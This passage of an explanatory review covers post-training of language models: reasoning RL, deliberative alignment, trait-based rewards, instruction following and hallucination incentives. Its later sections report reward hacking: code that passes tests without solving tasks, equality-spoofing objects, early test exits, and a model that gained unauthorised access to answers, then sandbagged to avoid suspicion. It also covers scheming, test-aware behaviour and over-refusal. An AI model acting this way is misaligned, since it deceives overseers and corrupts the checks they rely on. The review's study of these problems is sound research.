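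They also showed that a poor starting prompt can make the gains look larger. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small maths model from Alibaba, averaged 33.1% on five maths tests when given only the question, but 7.9% with DeepSeek's R1-Zero prompt. With suitable training questions, reinforcement learning brought the model to about 40% from either starting point. The gain was therefore about 7 points with the question alone and about 32 with the R1-Zero prompt, but most of the larger gain came from recovering ability that the prompt had suppressed.

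R1-Zero's results are harder to explain that way. Its accuracy on the hardest of the MATH dataset's five levels rose from about 55% to 90%. It also scored 88.1% on a 2024 Chinese olympiad. According to DeepSeek, the olympiad took place after the base model's data ended, so the model can't have memorised the answers. The word "wait" was nearly absent early in training and became common only after step 8,000, which Guo and colleagues present as a sign that new forms of reflection develop at particular stages. But DeepSeek doubled the limit on response length at step 8,200, and both performance and response length jumped then, so some of the change may reflect the higher limit.

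OpenAI's figures for o1 also suggest that it gained more than consistency. A majority vote over 64 answers raised GPT-4o's AIME score only from 9% to 13%, while o1 scored 74% with single answers. The comparison is imperfect because a majority vote discards a correct answer that appears only once or twice, and OpenAI didn't say which pretrained model o1 came from.

Even DeepSeek's account combines the two views. Guo and colleagues write that reinforcement learning lets new reasoning patterns emerge, but also that pretrained models already have substantial potential, and that hard questions, a reliable checker and enough computing power can unlock it. Experiments by Liu and colleagues support the second point. Reinforcement learning barely improved a small Llama model until they pretrained it further on mathematics.

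The two views are also less distinct for long solutions. Suppose a problem takes 200 steps and a model gets each one right 90% of the time, independently. It will solve the problem about once in 1.4 billion attempts. If training raises the reliability of each step to 99%, the model will succeed 13% of the time. Training has only made each step more reliable, but no realistic amount of sampling from the original model would have produced a solution. Practice on easier problems can provide that improvement. In one experiment by Liu and colleagues, training only on school arithmetic nearly doubled a model's accuracy on much harder tests. Training could develop long plans for gaming a grader in the same way, from steps that look harmless when the pretrained model takes them one at a time.

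## Since late 2024: training models to reason about written rules

Developers write rules about which requests an assistant should answer, because a program can't check this the way it can check a sum. Until late 2024, they mostly used the rules to label training data, and the model learned them only indirectly, from the labels. Deliberative alignment, which OpenAI announced in December 2024, teaches a reasoning model the text of the rules and trains it to reason about them before it answers.

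### Guessing the rule from examples

Suppose a developer's rules forbid instructions that help someone commit a crime but allow help with a person's own property. A user writes, "I bought a second-hand filing cabinet and the key is missing. How do I open it?" In RLHF, labelers who know the rules compare an explanation with a refusal and choose the explanation. When another user asks how to open a neighbour's shed, they choose the refusal.

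Suppose raters prefer a response that helps a user open their own locked cabinet, and prefer a refusal when the user asks about a neighbour's shed. The reward model is trained on these choices but not on the reasons for them. Ownership explains both choices, but so does a rule that allows cabinets and not sheds, or one that rejects any request containing the word "neighbour". More comparisons rule out some of these rules, but a policy trained with the reward model may still refuse to help someone locked out of their own shed, or help a burglar who doesn't mention whose cabinet it is.

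OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) argues that models complied with malicious requests and refused harmless ones partly because of this guesswork and partly because they had to answer at once, however complicated the request.

### Rules that only the grader reads

Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* used written principles in training before reasoning models existed. It started from a model trained only to be helpful. In one example, a user asked for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommended an app. The researchers asked the model what was harmful or illegal about its reply, and it answered that hacking someone's wifi invades their privacy. They then asked for a rewrite, and the model advised against the hacking. They repeated this cycle of critique and revision, drawing a principle at random each time, and fine-tuned a pretrained model on the final revisions.

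The second stage was RLHF, except that a language model replaced people in comparing replies to harmful prompts. The fine-tuned model wrote two replies to each of these prompts, and a language model picked the better one according to a principle. Anthropic mixed these choices with human comparisons for helpfulness and trained a reward model on both.

Crowdworkers preferred the resulting assistant to ones trained on human judgements of harm. This may be partly because they were told to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless replies, whereas crowdworkers in the earlier project had rewarded evasive ones. Anthropic used only about ten principles. Its researchers said they had chosen them in a "fairly ad hoc" way, and thought a wider group should rewrite them.

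OpenAI's rule-based rewards method, from 2024, broke the rules into small statements about an answer, such as "it contains a short apology" or "it lectures the user". A language model judged which statements were true, and a formula turned its judgements into part of the reward.

With either method, the grader reads the rules, but the model being trained gets only the grades. It therefore has no rule to consult for requests that aren't covered by its training examples.

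### Teaching the text of the rules

Guan, Joglekar and colleagues (2024) set out deliberative alignment in the paper that accompanied OpenAI's announcement. They call the written rules the specification. Training has five steps:

1. **Start without safety training.** The researchers take a reasoning model trained only to be helpful.
2. **Generate examples.** They give it a prompt from a known category of risk, with the rules for that category in its standing instructions. The model writes a chain of thought that refers to the rules, and then an answer.
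3. **Filter.** A judge, which is a language model that also has the rules, scores the results. The researchers keep the good ones.
4. **Fine-tune.** They delete the rules from the instructions and train the model on the prompt, the chain of thought and the answer.
5. **Reinforce.** The model answers safety prompts without the rules in front of it, and the judge rewards answers that comply. The judge sees the rules but not the chain of thought, because rewarding good-looking reasoning could teach the model to disguise its reasons.

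The rules were in the instructions when the model wrote its examples. Step 4 deletes them before training, so the model can reproduce the reasoning in those examples only by learning the content of the rules.

In the filing cabinet example, the model in step 2 might write that the rules forbid helping with crime, but that the user says the cabinet is theirs and nothing suggests otherwise. It then explains how to open the lock. After training, another user might ask how to open the cabinet in a manager's office before she gets back from lunch. The model can recall the same rule, notice that the cabinet belongs to someone else, and decline. A model trained with RLHF might also decline, if its reward model happened to learn something close to the concept of ownership. If it helped instead, the developer would have to collect more comparisons and hope that training on them fixed the problem.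 With deliberative alignment, the developer can rewrite the rule and generate new examples from it.

OpenAI published part of o1's reasoning about a harder case. A user encoded a question with a simple letter-substitution cipher and told the model to answer without printing the decoded message. The user wanted an untraceable way to pay for a pornographic website, so that the police couldn't find them. o1 decoded the text letter by letter and considered the rules. It wrote that running such a site might be legal but that hiding from the police suggested otherwise, and that the cipher was an attempt to trick it. It then refused.

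Astral Codex Ten's *Deliberative Alignment, And The Spec* describes deliberative alignment as Constitutional AI plus a chain of thought. BlueDot, which teaches AI safety courses, compares the last step to RLHF with an AI in place of the human labelers. Nobody has to write example answers or reasoning. Guan and colleagues consider this important because fewer people are qualified to write such examples as models improve. They would rather have human experts evaluate the finished model.

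### How well it worked

OpenAI compared o1 with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on two sets of prompts. StrongREJECT contains harmful requests, which OpenAI combined with jailbreaks, tricks meant to get around a model's training. XSTest contains harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process. A model could do well on just one of these sets by always refusing or never refusing. OpenAI reported that o1 resisted more jailbreaks without refusing more harmless questions.

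OpenAI's *o1 system card* (2024) describes further tests, including one on the most toxic conversations from WildChat, a public collection of a million ChatGPT conversations. An automated grader checked whether each output was unsafe under OpenAI's rules, which the judge used in training also had. If the grader and the judge misapplied a rule in the same way, the mistake would raise both the training reward and the test score.

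o1 also reasons at length and GPT-4o doesn't, so the comparison can't show how much the rules themselves contributed. Guan and colleagues looked into this by varying the stages of training. They found that fine-tuning on reasoning about the rules gave the model a strong start and that reinforcement learning then refined the reasoning. They also reported strong generalisation to safety situations unlike those in training, which is where learning from labels alone should do worst.

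In *On Deliberative Alignment*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that the results against jailbreaks were better than he would have expected. But he pointed out that people had designed those jailbreaks for models that don't deliberate, and that new ones could target the reasoning.

### What a rulebook leaves open

Mowshowitz's larger objection is that a model can know the rules without applying them as their writers would want. He thinks deliberative alignment helps a model with good aims avoid mistakes but only makes a model with bad aims better at pursuing them. He also worries that having a model judge its own outputs during training, without human feedback, will entrench any error in the starting model or the rules. People check the finished model, but they catch only the errors they can recognise.

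The worry about the judge is well founded, since a judge given the rules is still an imperfect grader, and a policy can learn to exploit its mistakes as it would a reward model's. The worry about aims is harder to test on models like o1. Guan and colleagues partly share it, writing that a more capable AI might reject the limits people set, or seek resources and self-preservation as a means to a goal that people gave it.

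Rules can also conflict or fail to cover a situation. One reader of Mowshowitz's essay asked what a model should do when an action has a small chance of breaking a serious rule and the alternative will almost certainly break a minor one. Another described machines whose manuals set firm limits. Experienced operators know that the engineers left a safety margin and that operators may have to use it in an emergency, but this isn't written in any manual.

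Studying cases may help with such gaps. *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes* (2026) describes a variant of deliberative alignment in which the model generates varied safety scenarios and learns from reasoning about them, without a fixed specification to filter the data. This made models less harmful and less likely to refuse harmless requests, and the researchers conclude that varied cases generalise better than a fixed list of rules. The method returns to learning from examples, which deliberative alignment was meant to improve on, but the model now reasons about each case, whereas an RLHF reward model is given only the verdict.

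In 2025 Schoen and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research extended deliberative alignment to scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers don't want, for example by deliberately doing badly at a task while appearing to cooperate. Such training is hard to test because a model that recognises a test can behave well for that reason alone.

### Rewarding good character

In June 2026 Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI published *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, a paper about training models to have general traits instead of training them on rules for particular requests. The idea came from emergent misalignment, the finding that training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, could make it deceptive or harmful in unrelated situations. Jagadeesh and colleagues asked whether good behaviour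 spreads in the same way.

They chose 15 traits, including truthfulness, fairness, openness to correction and care about risks that can't be undone. A language model wrote conversations that tested each trait in one of 12 fields, such as health, law or engineering, along with criteria for grading the response. In one conversation, a warehouse director wants brighter status lights on 620 robots before an important visit in 50 minutes. The change requires new firmware, and most of the robots are busy. The criteria favour a low-risk workaround, or a reversible update to a few robots on their chargers, and require the model to state the remaining risk.

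These conversations made up 5% of the reinforcement learning data, and the other 95% was OpenAI's standard mixture. The baseline model had the same starting point and compute but was trained only on the standard mixture.

| What replaced 5% of the standard data | Evaluations | Result compared with the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Trait conversations from all fields | 53, built independently of the training data | Better on 44, by a significant margin on 30; significantly worse on 3; average gain 9.1 points |
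| Health conversations only | 19, none about health | Better on 17, by a significant margin on 14; significantly worse on 1; average gain 11.3 points |
| Trait conversations from all fields, but with a reward for general helpfulness | 10 | No significant improvement; the model rewarded for traits improved significantly on 7 of these |

The most surprising result is that training on health conversations reduced reward hacking in coding. On an evaluation made up of coding tasks that were impossible to solve honestly, it raised the score for avoiding reward hacking from 0.14 to 0.40, which still leaves a lot of cheating. In the opposite experiment, the researchers removed all health and science conversations from the trait data, and the model still improved on health questions.

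The gains depended on grading each response for the trait. As the last row of the table shows, they disappeared when the researchers kept the same conversations but rewarded helpfulness and instruction following, the main aims of early RLHF.

Some of the improvement came from refusing more often. The trait-trained model refused 23.9% of requests in the alignment evaluations, compared with 13.2% for the baseline, and 2.7% of everyday requests, compared with 1.5%. But it still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations when the researchers compared only the cases in which neither model refused. It also scored higher than the baseline on graduate-level science and software engineering, so there was no sign of an alignment tax.

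The possibility that the model recognised the tests is harder to rule out. Sixteen of the 53 evaluations used data from real ChatGPT-style traffic, which a model is less likely to take for a test. The trained model did better on 14 of these 16, but the average gain was only 3.6 points. The average across all 53 implies a gain of about 11.5 points on the other 37. Real users may give a model fewer chances to misbehave, but the gap is also consistent with the model behaving somewhat better when it suspected a test. Good scores also don't show why a model behaves well. It could be acting on beliefs about what graders reward. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) set out to measure this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*.

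The training also made good behaviour harder to override with instructions. When the researchers told the models to play a careless medical adviser, the baseline's average score on health evaluations fell from 0.40 to 0.14, while the trained model's fell from 0.46 to 0.34. Both models responded about equally to instructions to be a careful adviser.

In another test, the researchers fine-tuned models to give bad medical advice. Scores on a set of questions about alignment fell by 0.46 for a model with no reinforcement learning and by 0.07 for the trait-trained model. Ordinary reinforcement learning might have given the same protection, since the comparison model had none. Jagadeesh and colleagues also warn that a method for entrenching good traits could entrench bad ones.

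### An open replication

OpenAI didn't release its training data, so Samyani and Jozdien built their own for *Beneficial Trait RL* (2026) and tried to repeat the main results on open models. They mixed trait conversations with ordinary tasks with checkable answers, and trained for 100 steps with GRPO, the algorithm DeepSeek used for R1.

The training worked on GPT-OSS-20B, a 20-billion-parameter model whose weights OpenAI has published. The model improved on the traits in fields left out of training, did better on separate alignment tests and became harder to steer with harmful personas. The results were much weaker on two other models, Nemotron-3.5-Lightning-30B-A3B and Inkling-2-Small. Samyani and Jozdien suggest that their synthetic data may not have been good enough to improve these models, and that newer models may have less room to improve.

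Both explanations are plausible but untested, and the clear success came on a model that OpenAI itself had trained. The replication makes it less likely that the original result depended on something peculiar to OpenAI's private data, but it is weaker evidence that developers would see the same gains with any model they chose.

### Rewards or better generalisation

Pachocki distinguishes between rewarding good behaviour and improving what a model generalises from its pretraining data. Trait training does the first, but its results are hard to explain unless it also does some form of the second, because a conversation about Crohn's disease contains nothing that would teach a model not to cheat at programming.

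Jagadeesh and colleagues favour an explanation that Marks, Lindsey and Olah at Anthropic proposed in 2026, in which a model learns to imitate many kinds of character during pretraining, and later training selects and refines one of them, the assistant. Rewarding honesty about medicine would then strengthen an honest character, which also behaves honestly when it writes code. The trait study supports this explanation but doesn't prove it. Across OpenAI's models, scores on different alignment evaluations were weakly correlated, with an average correlation of 0.11. That suggests some shared cause, though a single "good character" would probably produce stronger correlations.

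If a model's character comes from text, developers can also try to change it with text. *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), by Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic, tested this approach. As Jagadeesh and colleagues describe it, training on documents that explained the reasons for good behaviour improved a model's conduct in new situations more than training on demonstrations alone, and some of the benefit survived later reinforcement learning. An earlier Anthropic experiment found that a single general principle, to do what is best for humanity, partly addressed problems that a longer list named individually. According to Jagadeesh and colleagues' shorter account, OpenAI's trait study deliberately used no such documents, so it tested what rewards could do without them.

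Trait training and Anthropic's constitutional method both base rewards on someone's written description of good behaviour. In *Constitutional AI*, a language model grades replies against written principles, and in the trait study, responses earn rewards for meeting written criteria. The Decoder called the two methods fundamentally different, which is too strong for the reward stage. Both methods differ more from training on explanations, which tries to change the model's tendencies before any grader scores them.

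Those tendencies also seem to limit deliberative alignment. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) attributes unsafe behaviour in models trained this way to their base models, and uses this attribution to make their answers safer at inference time.

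## Since 2025: instruction following and truthfulness in reasoning models

InstructGPT followed instructions better than GPT-3, and it made things up about half as often on tasks that should rely only on the prompt. The simplest form of RLVR checks only whether the final answer is correct, so a correct answer in the wrong format gets full marks, and an honest "I don't know" gets the same zero as a wrong guess. From 2025, researchers tested how well models trained to reason still followed instructions and avoided making things up.

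### Correct sums in the wrong format

*Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (Fu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) introduces MathIF, a benchmark of 420 maths problems ranging from primary school to olympiad level. Each problem comes with one to three extra instructions that a short program can check. These set a maximum length, require a certain language or keyword, restrict the format (for example, no commas or exactly three bullet points), or fix how the answer begins or ends.

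Suppose a user asks for the sum of the primes below 20 and adds two of MathIF's instructions: use no commas, and finish with the exact phrase "Any other questions?" The table shows three invented answers.

| Answer | Total correct? | No commas? | Required ending? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The primes are 2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17 and 19. They add up to 77. Any other questions? | Yes | No | Yes |
| 2 + 3 + 5 + 7 + 11 + 13 + 17 + 19 = 77. Any other questions? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
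| Any other questions? | No | Yes | Yes |

If a checker tests only the total, the first two answers get the same score, so training gives the model no reason to avoid commas. If it tests only the added instructions, the last two answers get the same score.

Fu and colleagues tested 23 open reasoning models, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, on maths problems with added instructions. The best, Qwen3-14B, followed every instruction on 50.7% of the problems. Larger models were not always better at this, as a 70-billion-parameter Llama model fine-tuned on R1's reasoning scored 41.4% and Qwen3-4B scored 44.1%. The added instructions also made 21 of the 23 models worse at the maths. Qwen3-14B's share of correct answers fell from 71.4% to 64.3%.

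Low scores alone don't show that reasoning training made the models worse, because they might have scored just as low before it. The researchers therefore trained four small Qwen2.5 models themselves. The table shows the results for the general 7-billion-parameter model.

| Training | Obeyed every instruction (%) | Average maths accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.0 | 13.6 |
| SFT on long chains of thought | 7.9 | 23.1 |
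| The same SFT, then reinforcement learning | 7.6 | 32.8 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 10.5 | 28.4 |
| Reinforcement learning, with a small reward for marking off the reasoning | 14.5 | 24.8 |

This model got much better at maths but, in the worst case, became half as likely to follow instructions. The other three started at 10% or below and lost at most about 2 points, or nine problems out of 420. Instruction following declined fairly consistently, but only one model showed a large loss.

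### How reasoning crowds out an instruction

Fu and colleagues suspect that a long chain of thought puts too much text between the instruction and the answer. In the three models they examined, those with longer chains of thought followed instructions less often. This is weak evidence, because models also followed instructions less often on hard problems, which tend to need longer chains. Two interventions give better evidence. When they kept a small model reasoning by adding the word "Wait" each time it was about to stop, it followed fewer instructions. When they repeated the instructions at the end of the chain, Qwen3-32B followed all of them on 59.3% of problems instead of 43.8%, but its maths accuracy fell from 70.0% to 63.8%.

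In *When Thinking Fails*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested instruction following outside mathematics. They used IFEval, a set of 541 prompts with simple checkable instructions, and ComplexBench, a set of 1,150 prompts containing instructions that depend on one another. Asking models to think step by step lowered the IFEval scores of 13 of 14 models and the ComplexBench scores of all 14. Llama 3 8B fell from 75.2% to 59.0% on IFEval.

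Models trained to reason lost far less. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 90.6% on IFEval without its thinking mode and 90.2% with it, while DeepSeek-V3 scored 85.2% and R1 83.3%. R1 and V3 also differ in other parts of their training, so the gap between them may not come from reasoning. The largest losses in this study came from prompting ordinary models to reason, which they had little training in.

Li and colleagues read the cases where reasoning changed the result. Reasoning helped models produce valid JSON, a strict data format, or use the letter q six times. It hurt when a model planned the content carefully but broke the word limit, or when it added a helpful English translation to an answer that was supposed to be entirely in another language.

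They also measured attention, the weights that determine how much each earlier token influences the next one. Models usually gave less attention to the instructions while writing the final answer if they had reasoned first. Some of this drop is unavoidable, because the weights add up to one and a longer text has more tokens to share them. But in the small Qwen model that the researchers analysed by layer, the drop was larger on average when reasoning made the result worse, which the extra length alone doesn't obviously explain.

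Unlike Fu and colleagues, Li and colleagues found no meaningful relation between the length of the reasoning and how well models followed instructions. The studies may have covered different ranges of length, since Fu and colleagues used maths problems and allowed up to 16,384 tokens.

What the model reasons about also seems to matter. Li and colleagues trained a classifier to decide when a model should reason, which raised Llama 3 8B's IFEval score to 69.7%, still below its score without reasoning. Having a model review its own draft worked better for strong models. DeepSeek-V3 reached 88.3% this way, higher than when it answered directly. Weak models often got worse, probably because they are bad at evaluating their own drafts.

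Models are especially bad at following instructions about their chain of thought. *ReasonIF* (2025), from Together AI and Stanford, tested whether open models, including R1, would reason in a particular language, format or length when told to. Even the best model followed the instructions in fewer than 25% of its chains, and compliance fell further on harder tasks. Simple RLVR does little to train this compliance, since it doesn't grade the reasoning.

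### Training on instructions a program can check

If the reward leaves out instruction following, developers can add it. Lambert and colleagues did this for Tülu 3, and *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) developed the method further. An earlier test, IFEval, uses only 25 types of constraint, and models with as few as 2 billion parameters had scored above 80% on it, largely by overfitting to those types. The paper therefore introduced IFBench, which adds 58 unfamiliar constraints to requests from real users. One constraint requires the response to contain two statements for every question. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored below 50% on IFBench.

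The researchers combined IFEval's constraints with 29 new training constraints, attached up to five or six to each prompt, and used GRPO to reward the model for each constraint it met. A Tülu 3 model with 8 billion parameters improved from 25.5% to 44.6% on IFBench and from 81.1% to 92.2% on IFEval. But its win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general requests, fell from 33.5% to 21.3%.

One output shows why. The prompt asked how far a flower shop should cut its prices to maximise profit, and required at least 972 words, six highlighted sections and certain keywords, including "shoulder" and "interview". The model kept repeating the keywords in bold and never discussed the flowers.

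Pyatkin and colleagues tried to prevent this exploitation of the constraint grader by adding a reward model of human preference, the older grader used in RLHF. An answer that met the constraints gained a point if the reward model scored it above a threshold and lost half a point if it scored lower. The AlpacaEval score recovered to 31.6%, but the IFBench score fell back to 30%, erasing most of the improvement on unfamiliar constraints.

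*Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* measured the same problem in five setups of Qwen3 and Tülu 3 models. Training on constraints raised average compliance on IFBench from 27.0% to 44.9% but lowered the quality of the answers, as judged by GPT-5.6 Sol, from 4.5 to 3.0 out of 10. For example, one prompt asked what a piece of code did and forbade using any word more than five times. The original model gave a decent explanation within that limit, but the trained model replied "config".

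The researchers trace the fault to a missing term. By Bayes' rule, the answers a user wants are those that maximise:

log P(constraints met | answer, request) + log P(answer | request)

The checker's reward is a proxy for the first term and leaves out the second, which is how plausible the answer would be if the user had made the request without constraints. "Config" satisfies the constraint, but it would be a very unlikely answer to an unconstrained request to explain a function.

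On Qwen3-1.7B, strengthening the KL penalty enough to restore the original quality cut the gain in compliance from 19.2 points to 0.8. Rewarding the second term directly also failed, because the model learned to write long, repetitive text, which is easy to predict. The paper's method, CALIF, instead gives a small bonus when an answer's likelihood falls between those of two reference answers from the original model, one written with the constraints and one without. An answer above that range earns nothing. With CALIF, quality stayed at 4.6 and average compliance rose to 34.6%, but this rise was less than half of the earlier gain.

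Programs also can't check many ordinary instructions, such as a request for a friendly tone. *VerIF* (2025) combines code with a language model that judges constraints. Training without the language model lowered the trained model's score on CFBench, another instruction-following test, from 72% to 59%. The language model lets training cover more of what users ask for, but it is also another grader that a policy can learn to exploit.

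### Scores on newer models

Models follow instructions much better than they did in early 2025. In May, Ai2 (2026), the institute that built IFBench, reported scores of 82.9% for xAI's Grok 4.20, 77.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 75.9% for GPT-5.5. Grok 4.3 leads Artificial Analysis' live ranking, *IFBench Benchmark*, with 83.3%. Progress has been uneven. Claude Opus 4.7 was near the top of Artificial Analysis' broader index of ability, but it and two other leading Claude models scored only between 54.3% and 58.6% on IFBench. An Artificial Analysis staff member told Ai2 that training on code and tool use rarely improves precise instruction following.

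These scores don't compare the same model with and without reasoning, so they can't show whether reasoning still makes models worse at following instructions. They also don't reliably rank models by helpfulness. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* had three strong models judge IFBench answers and found that the frontier models that met more constraints tended to give worse answers. Without the constraints, all the frontier models tested both ways answered well. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 9.3 out of 10 for one explanation, but when the prompt also required exactly five numbers, it replied only "No. 0 1 2 3 4," and scored 2.0.

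The gap that MathIF measured in small open models has therefore only partly narrowed. The best newer models satisfy the constraints in about four in five of IFBench's prompts, but some do so by neglecting the request itself and still get full credit.

### Why guessing pays

A hallucination is a plausible false statement from a language model. Reasoning can prevent some hallucinations by letting the model work out an answer from the question, but it can't supply facts the model never learned. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and it answered 2 or 3 each time. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled out the word letter by letter and correctly counted one. But when they asked R1 for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation, it invented one and gave the wrong university and year.

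Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining makes such errors likely even if every training document is true. To write only true statements, a model must be able to distinguish them from false ones. They prove that its error rate is at least roughly twice the rate at which it would misclassify statements in a test where half are true and half are false. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one it hasn't learned. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, they predict that a base model will invent at least about 20% of the birthdays it is asked for.

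Later training could teach a model to avoid these errors by saying "I don't know", but the usual scoring discourages that answer. Suppose a model is 20% sure of an answer. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one earns 0, guessing earns 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 points on average, while "I don't know" earns 0. If a wrong answer instead loses 1 point, guessing earns 0.2 × 1 − 0.8 × 1 = −0.6 points on average, so the model should abstain.

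To make guessing worthwhile only above some confidence t, Kalai and colleagues set the penalty for a wrong answer at t/(1 − t). For a model with confidence p, the expected score from guessing is then p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t), which simplifies to (p − t)/(1 − t). This is positive exactly when p exceeds t.

| Cost of a wrong answer | Average score for guessing at 20% confidence | Guessing pays above |
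|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0% |
| 0.25 | 0 | 20% |
| 1 | −0.6 | 50% |
| 9 | −7.0 | 90% |

Nine of the ten popular benchmarks the researchers examined give no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gives only partial credit. Developers who choose models by these scores will favour the ones that guess. Adding a separate test for hallucination doesn't help much if all the main tests reward guessing, so they want each question in the main tests to include a confidence threshold and a penalty for wrong answers.

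The same arithmetic applies in RLVR if "I don't know" and a wrong answer both receive a reward of zero. Suppose GRPO samples ten responses to one question. Five are "I don't know" and five are guesses, one of which is right.

| Answer | Advantage if wrong answers score 0 | Advantage if wrong answers score −1 |
|---|---|---|
| The right guess | +3.00 | +2.03 |
| Each of the four wrong guesses | −0.33 | −1.09 |
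| Each "I don't know" | −0.33 | +0.47 |

Without a penalty for wrong answers, training discourages abstaining as much as answering wrongly, so a single lucky guess makes guessing the better strategy overall. Adding the penalty makes the model more likely to abstain.

Kalai and colleagues didn't train a model to test their proposal, and their argument concerns incentives, so we can't tell from it how much of today's hallucination comes from scoring. The proposal also requires models that can judge their own confidence, an ability that GPT-4 partly lost in post-training.

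### Steps that the source doesn't support

An outcome reward can also encourage a model to make things up in its reasoning. In *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps*, Nie, Deng and colleagues (2026) gave small reasoning models a passage and a question about it, much like the tasks on which InstructGPT had improved. A language model then judged whether the passage supported each sentence of the reasoning and the final answer.

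Before any further training, a 1.5-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on R1's reasoning gave answers supported by the passage in 67% of cases, but only 6% of its chains of thought were fully supported. Many of the unsupported sentences had little to do with the answer. When the researchers counted only the steps most relevant to the answer, 39% of the chains were fully supported.

They then trained models with GRPO, rewarding only correct answers. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, unsupported reasoning became more common while the final answers became better supported. The researchers' explanation is that the reward reinforces everything in a chain that ends correctly, including the invented parts. They report this trend in the reasoning for one model on one dataset. The final answers of three models varied:

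| Model | Answers the passage supports, before → after (%) | Answer accuracy, before → after (F1 score) |
|---|---|---|
| R1-distilled Qwen, 1.5B | 66.2 → 77.3 | 44.9 → 38.7 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 81.3 → 80.0 | 60.2 → 63.7 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 90.1 → 81.8 | 69.3 → 69.9 |

To test whether the invented steps do harm when the answer is right, Nie and colleagues had GPT-5.2 write new questions about those steps. The 1.5-billion-parameter model gave unsupported answers to 59% of these questions, and Qwen3-1.7B to 49%. Those rates are inflated because the researchers kept only the question in every five that caused the most errors. But they show that some invented steps reflect a misreading of the passage that can resurface in an answer.

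Rewarding supported steps as well as correct answers made the final answers better supported in all three models. It also led to a form of reward hacking in which models wrote true sentences that added nothing, so the researchers had to penalise repetition. Larger models may behave differently, since the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models in the initial comparison gave better-supported answers than the smallest ones.

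### An alignment tax in reverse?

Fu and colleagues report that training models for ability makes them worse at following instructions, which is close to the reverse of the 2022 alignment tax. They consider this trade-off inherent in current methods.

The evidence on instruction following fits neglect during training better than an inherent conflict with reasoning. Pyatkin and colleagues trained three pretrained models to reason before answering and rewarded them for meeting constraints. Two of them reached about 54% on IFBench and the third, OLMo 2, reached 46.6%. Models from the same families that had already been tuned as assistants, then trained on constraints without the reasoning format, reached about 45%. The starting models differed too, so reasoning may not explain the whole gap, but it didn't prevent the models from learning to follow constraints. OpenAI reduced the original alignment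 tax in a similar way, by adding the neglected pretraining text back into the objective. Pretraining text exercises many skills at once, though, while a constraint checker rewards only the constraints someone has programmed.

Truthfulness is different because a reward that treats abstaining like an error encourages guessing, and correcting this lowers measured accuracy. If a model is 20% confident on each of 100 questions, abstaining avoids about 80 false answers but gives up about 20 correct ones. The more honest model would therefore score about 20 points lower on a leaderboard that counts only correct answers.

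## Since 2025: reasoning models that game their graders

DeepSeek trained R1's reasoning on rule-based checks because it expected a policy to exploit any learned reward model. A policy can still exploit a fixed checker, although people often claim that such checkers remove reward hacking altogether. This is nearly impossible when the checker only compares two numbers, as it does for a sum, but the checker for code is usually a set of tests that cover only a few of the things a program has to do.

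### Passing the tests without solving the task

Suppose a user asks for a function that adds up the primes below any number n. The checker runs it with n set to 10, 20 and 30, and gives a reward of 1 if the results are 17, 77 and 129. All five of these invented programs could earn the reward.

| Program | The three tests | Tests with other values of n |
|---|---|---|
| Tries every possible divisor of each number | Passes | Passes |
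| Counts 2, 3, 5 and any larger number that none of them divides | Passes | Fails from n = 50, because it counts 49 |
| Looks n up in a list with three entries | Passes | Fails |
| Returns an object that counts as equal to anything | Passes | Passes |
| Ends the test run early and reports success | Passes | Passes |

The second program contains an ordinary mistake and the third is a cheat, but more tests would expose both. More tests wouldn't catch the last two, because they exploit the way the checker compares or collects results. The checker will reward these tricks every time until the developer notices the weakness and fixes it.

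Hard tasks give the strongest push towards such tricks. In GRPO, the only successful attempt in a group of eight gets an advantage of +2.65. If the model can't solve the task honestly but passes once by cheating, that attempt gets the advantage. The trick can be rare at first. In a run as long as R1-Zero's, with about 5.3 million answers, a trick tried once in a million answers would turn up about five times.

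This also weakens the argument for dropping the KL penalty. A checker has flaws from the start, and the penalty helps stop rare exploits of those flaws from becoming common in the policy's outputs.

A checker can also reward the wrong thing even when it has no bugs. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* describes tasks in which a model sees examples and must work out a general rule, such as "trains carrying red cars go east". Models trained with RLVR stopped producing rules and instead listed the label for each example. The checker tested only whether the output labelled the examples correctly, so a list scored as well as a rule.

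### Cheating in training and evaluation

In 2025 Baker and colleagues at OpenAI reported that frontier reasoning models trained on coding tasks had learned to make tests pass without doing the work, and often wrote that they intended to. The same year METR, which evaluates AI models, found that recent models sometimes exploited bugs in its scoring code or tampered with a task's setup. Reward hacking therefore occurred in leading developers' models, not only in small models and with deliberately weak checkers.

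*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) collects more recent cases. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, the model hid code that revealed information about a task's secret tests in its intermediate submissions. METR detected cheating more often in Sol than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same setup. Anthropic described a version of Claude Mythos that gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

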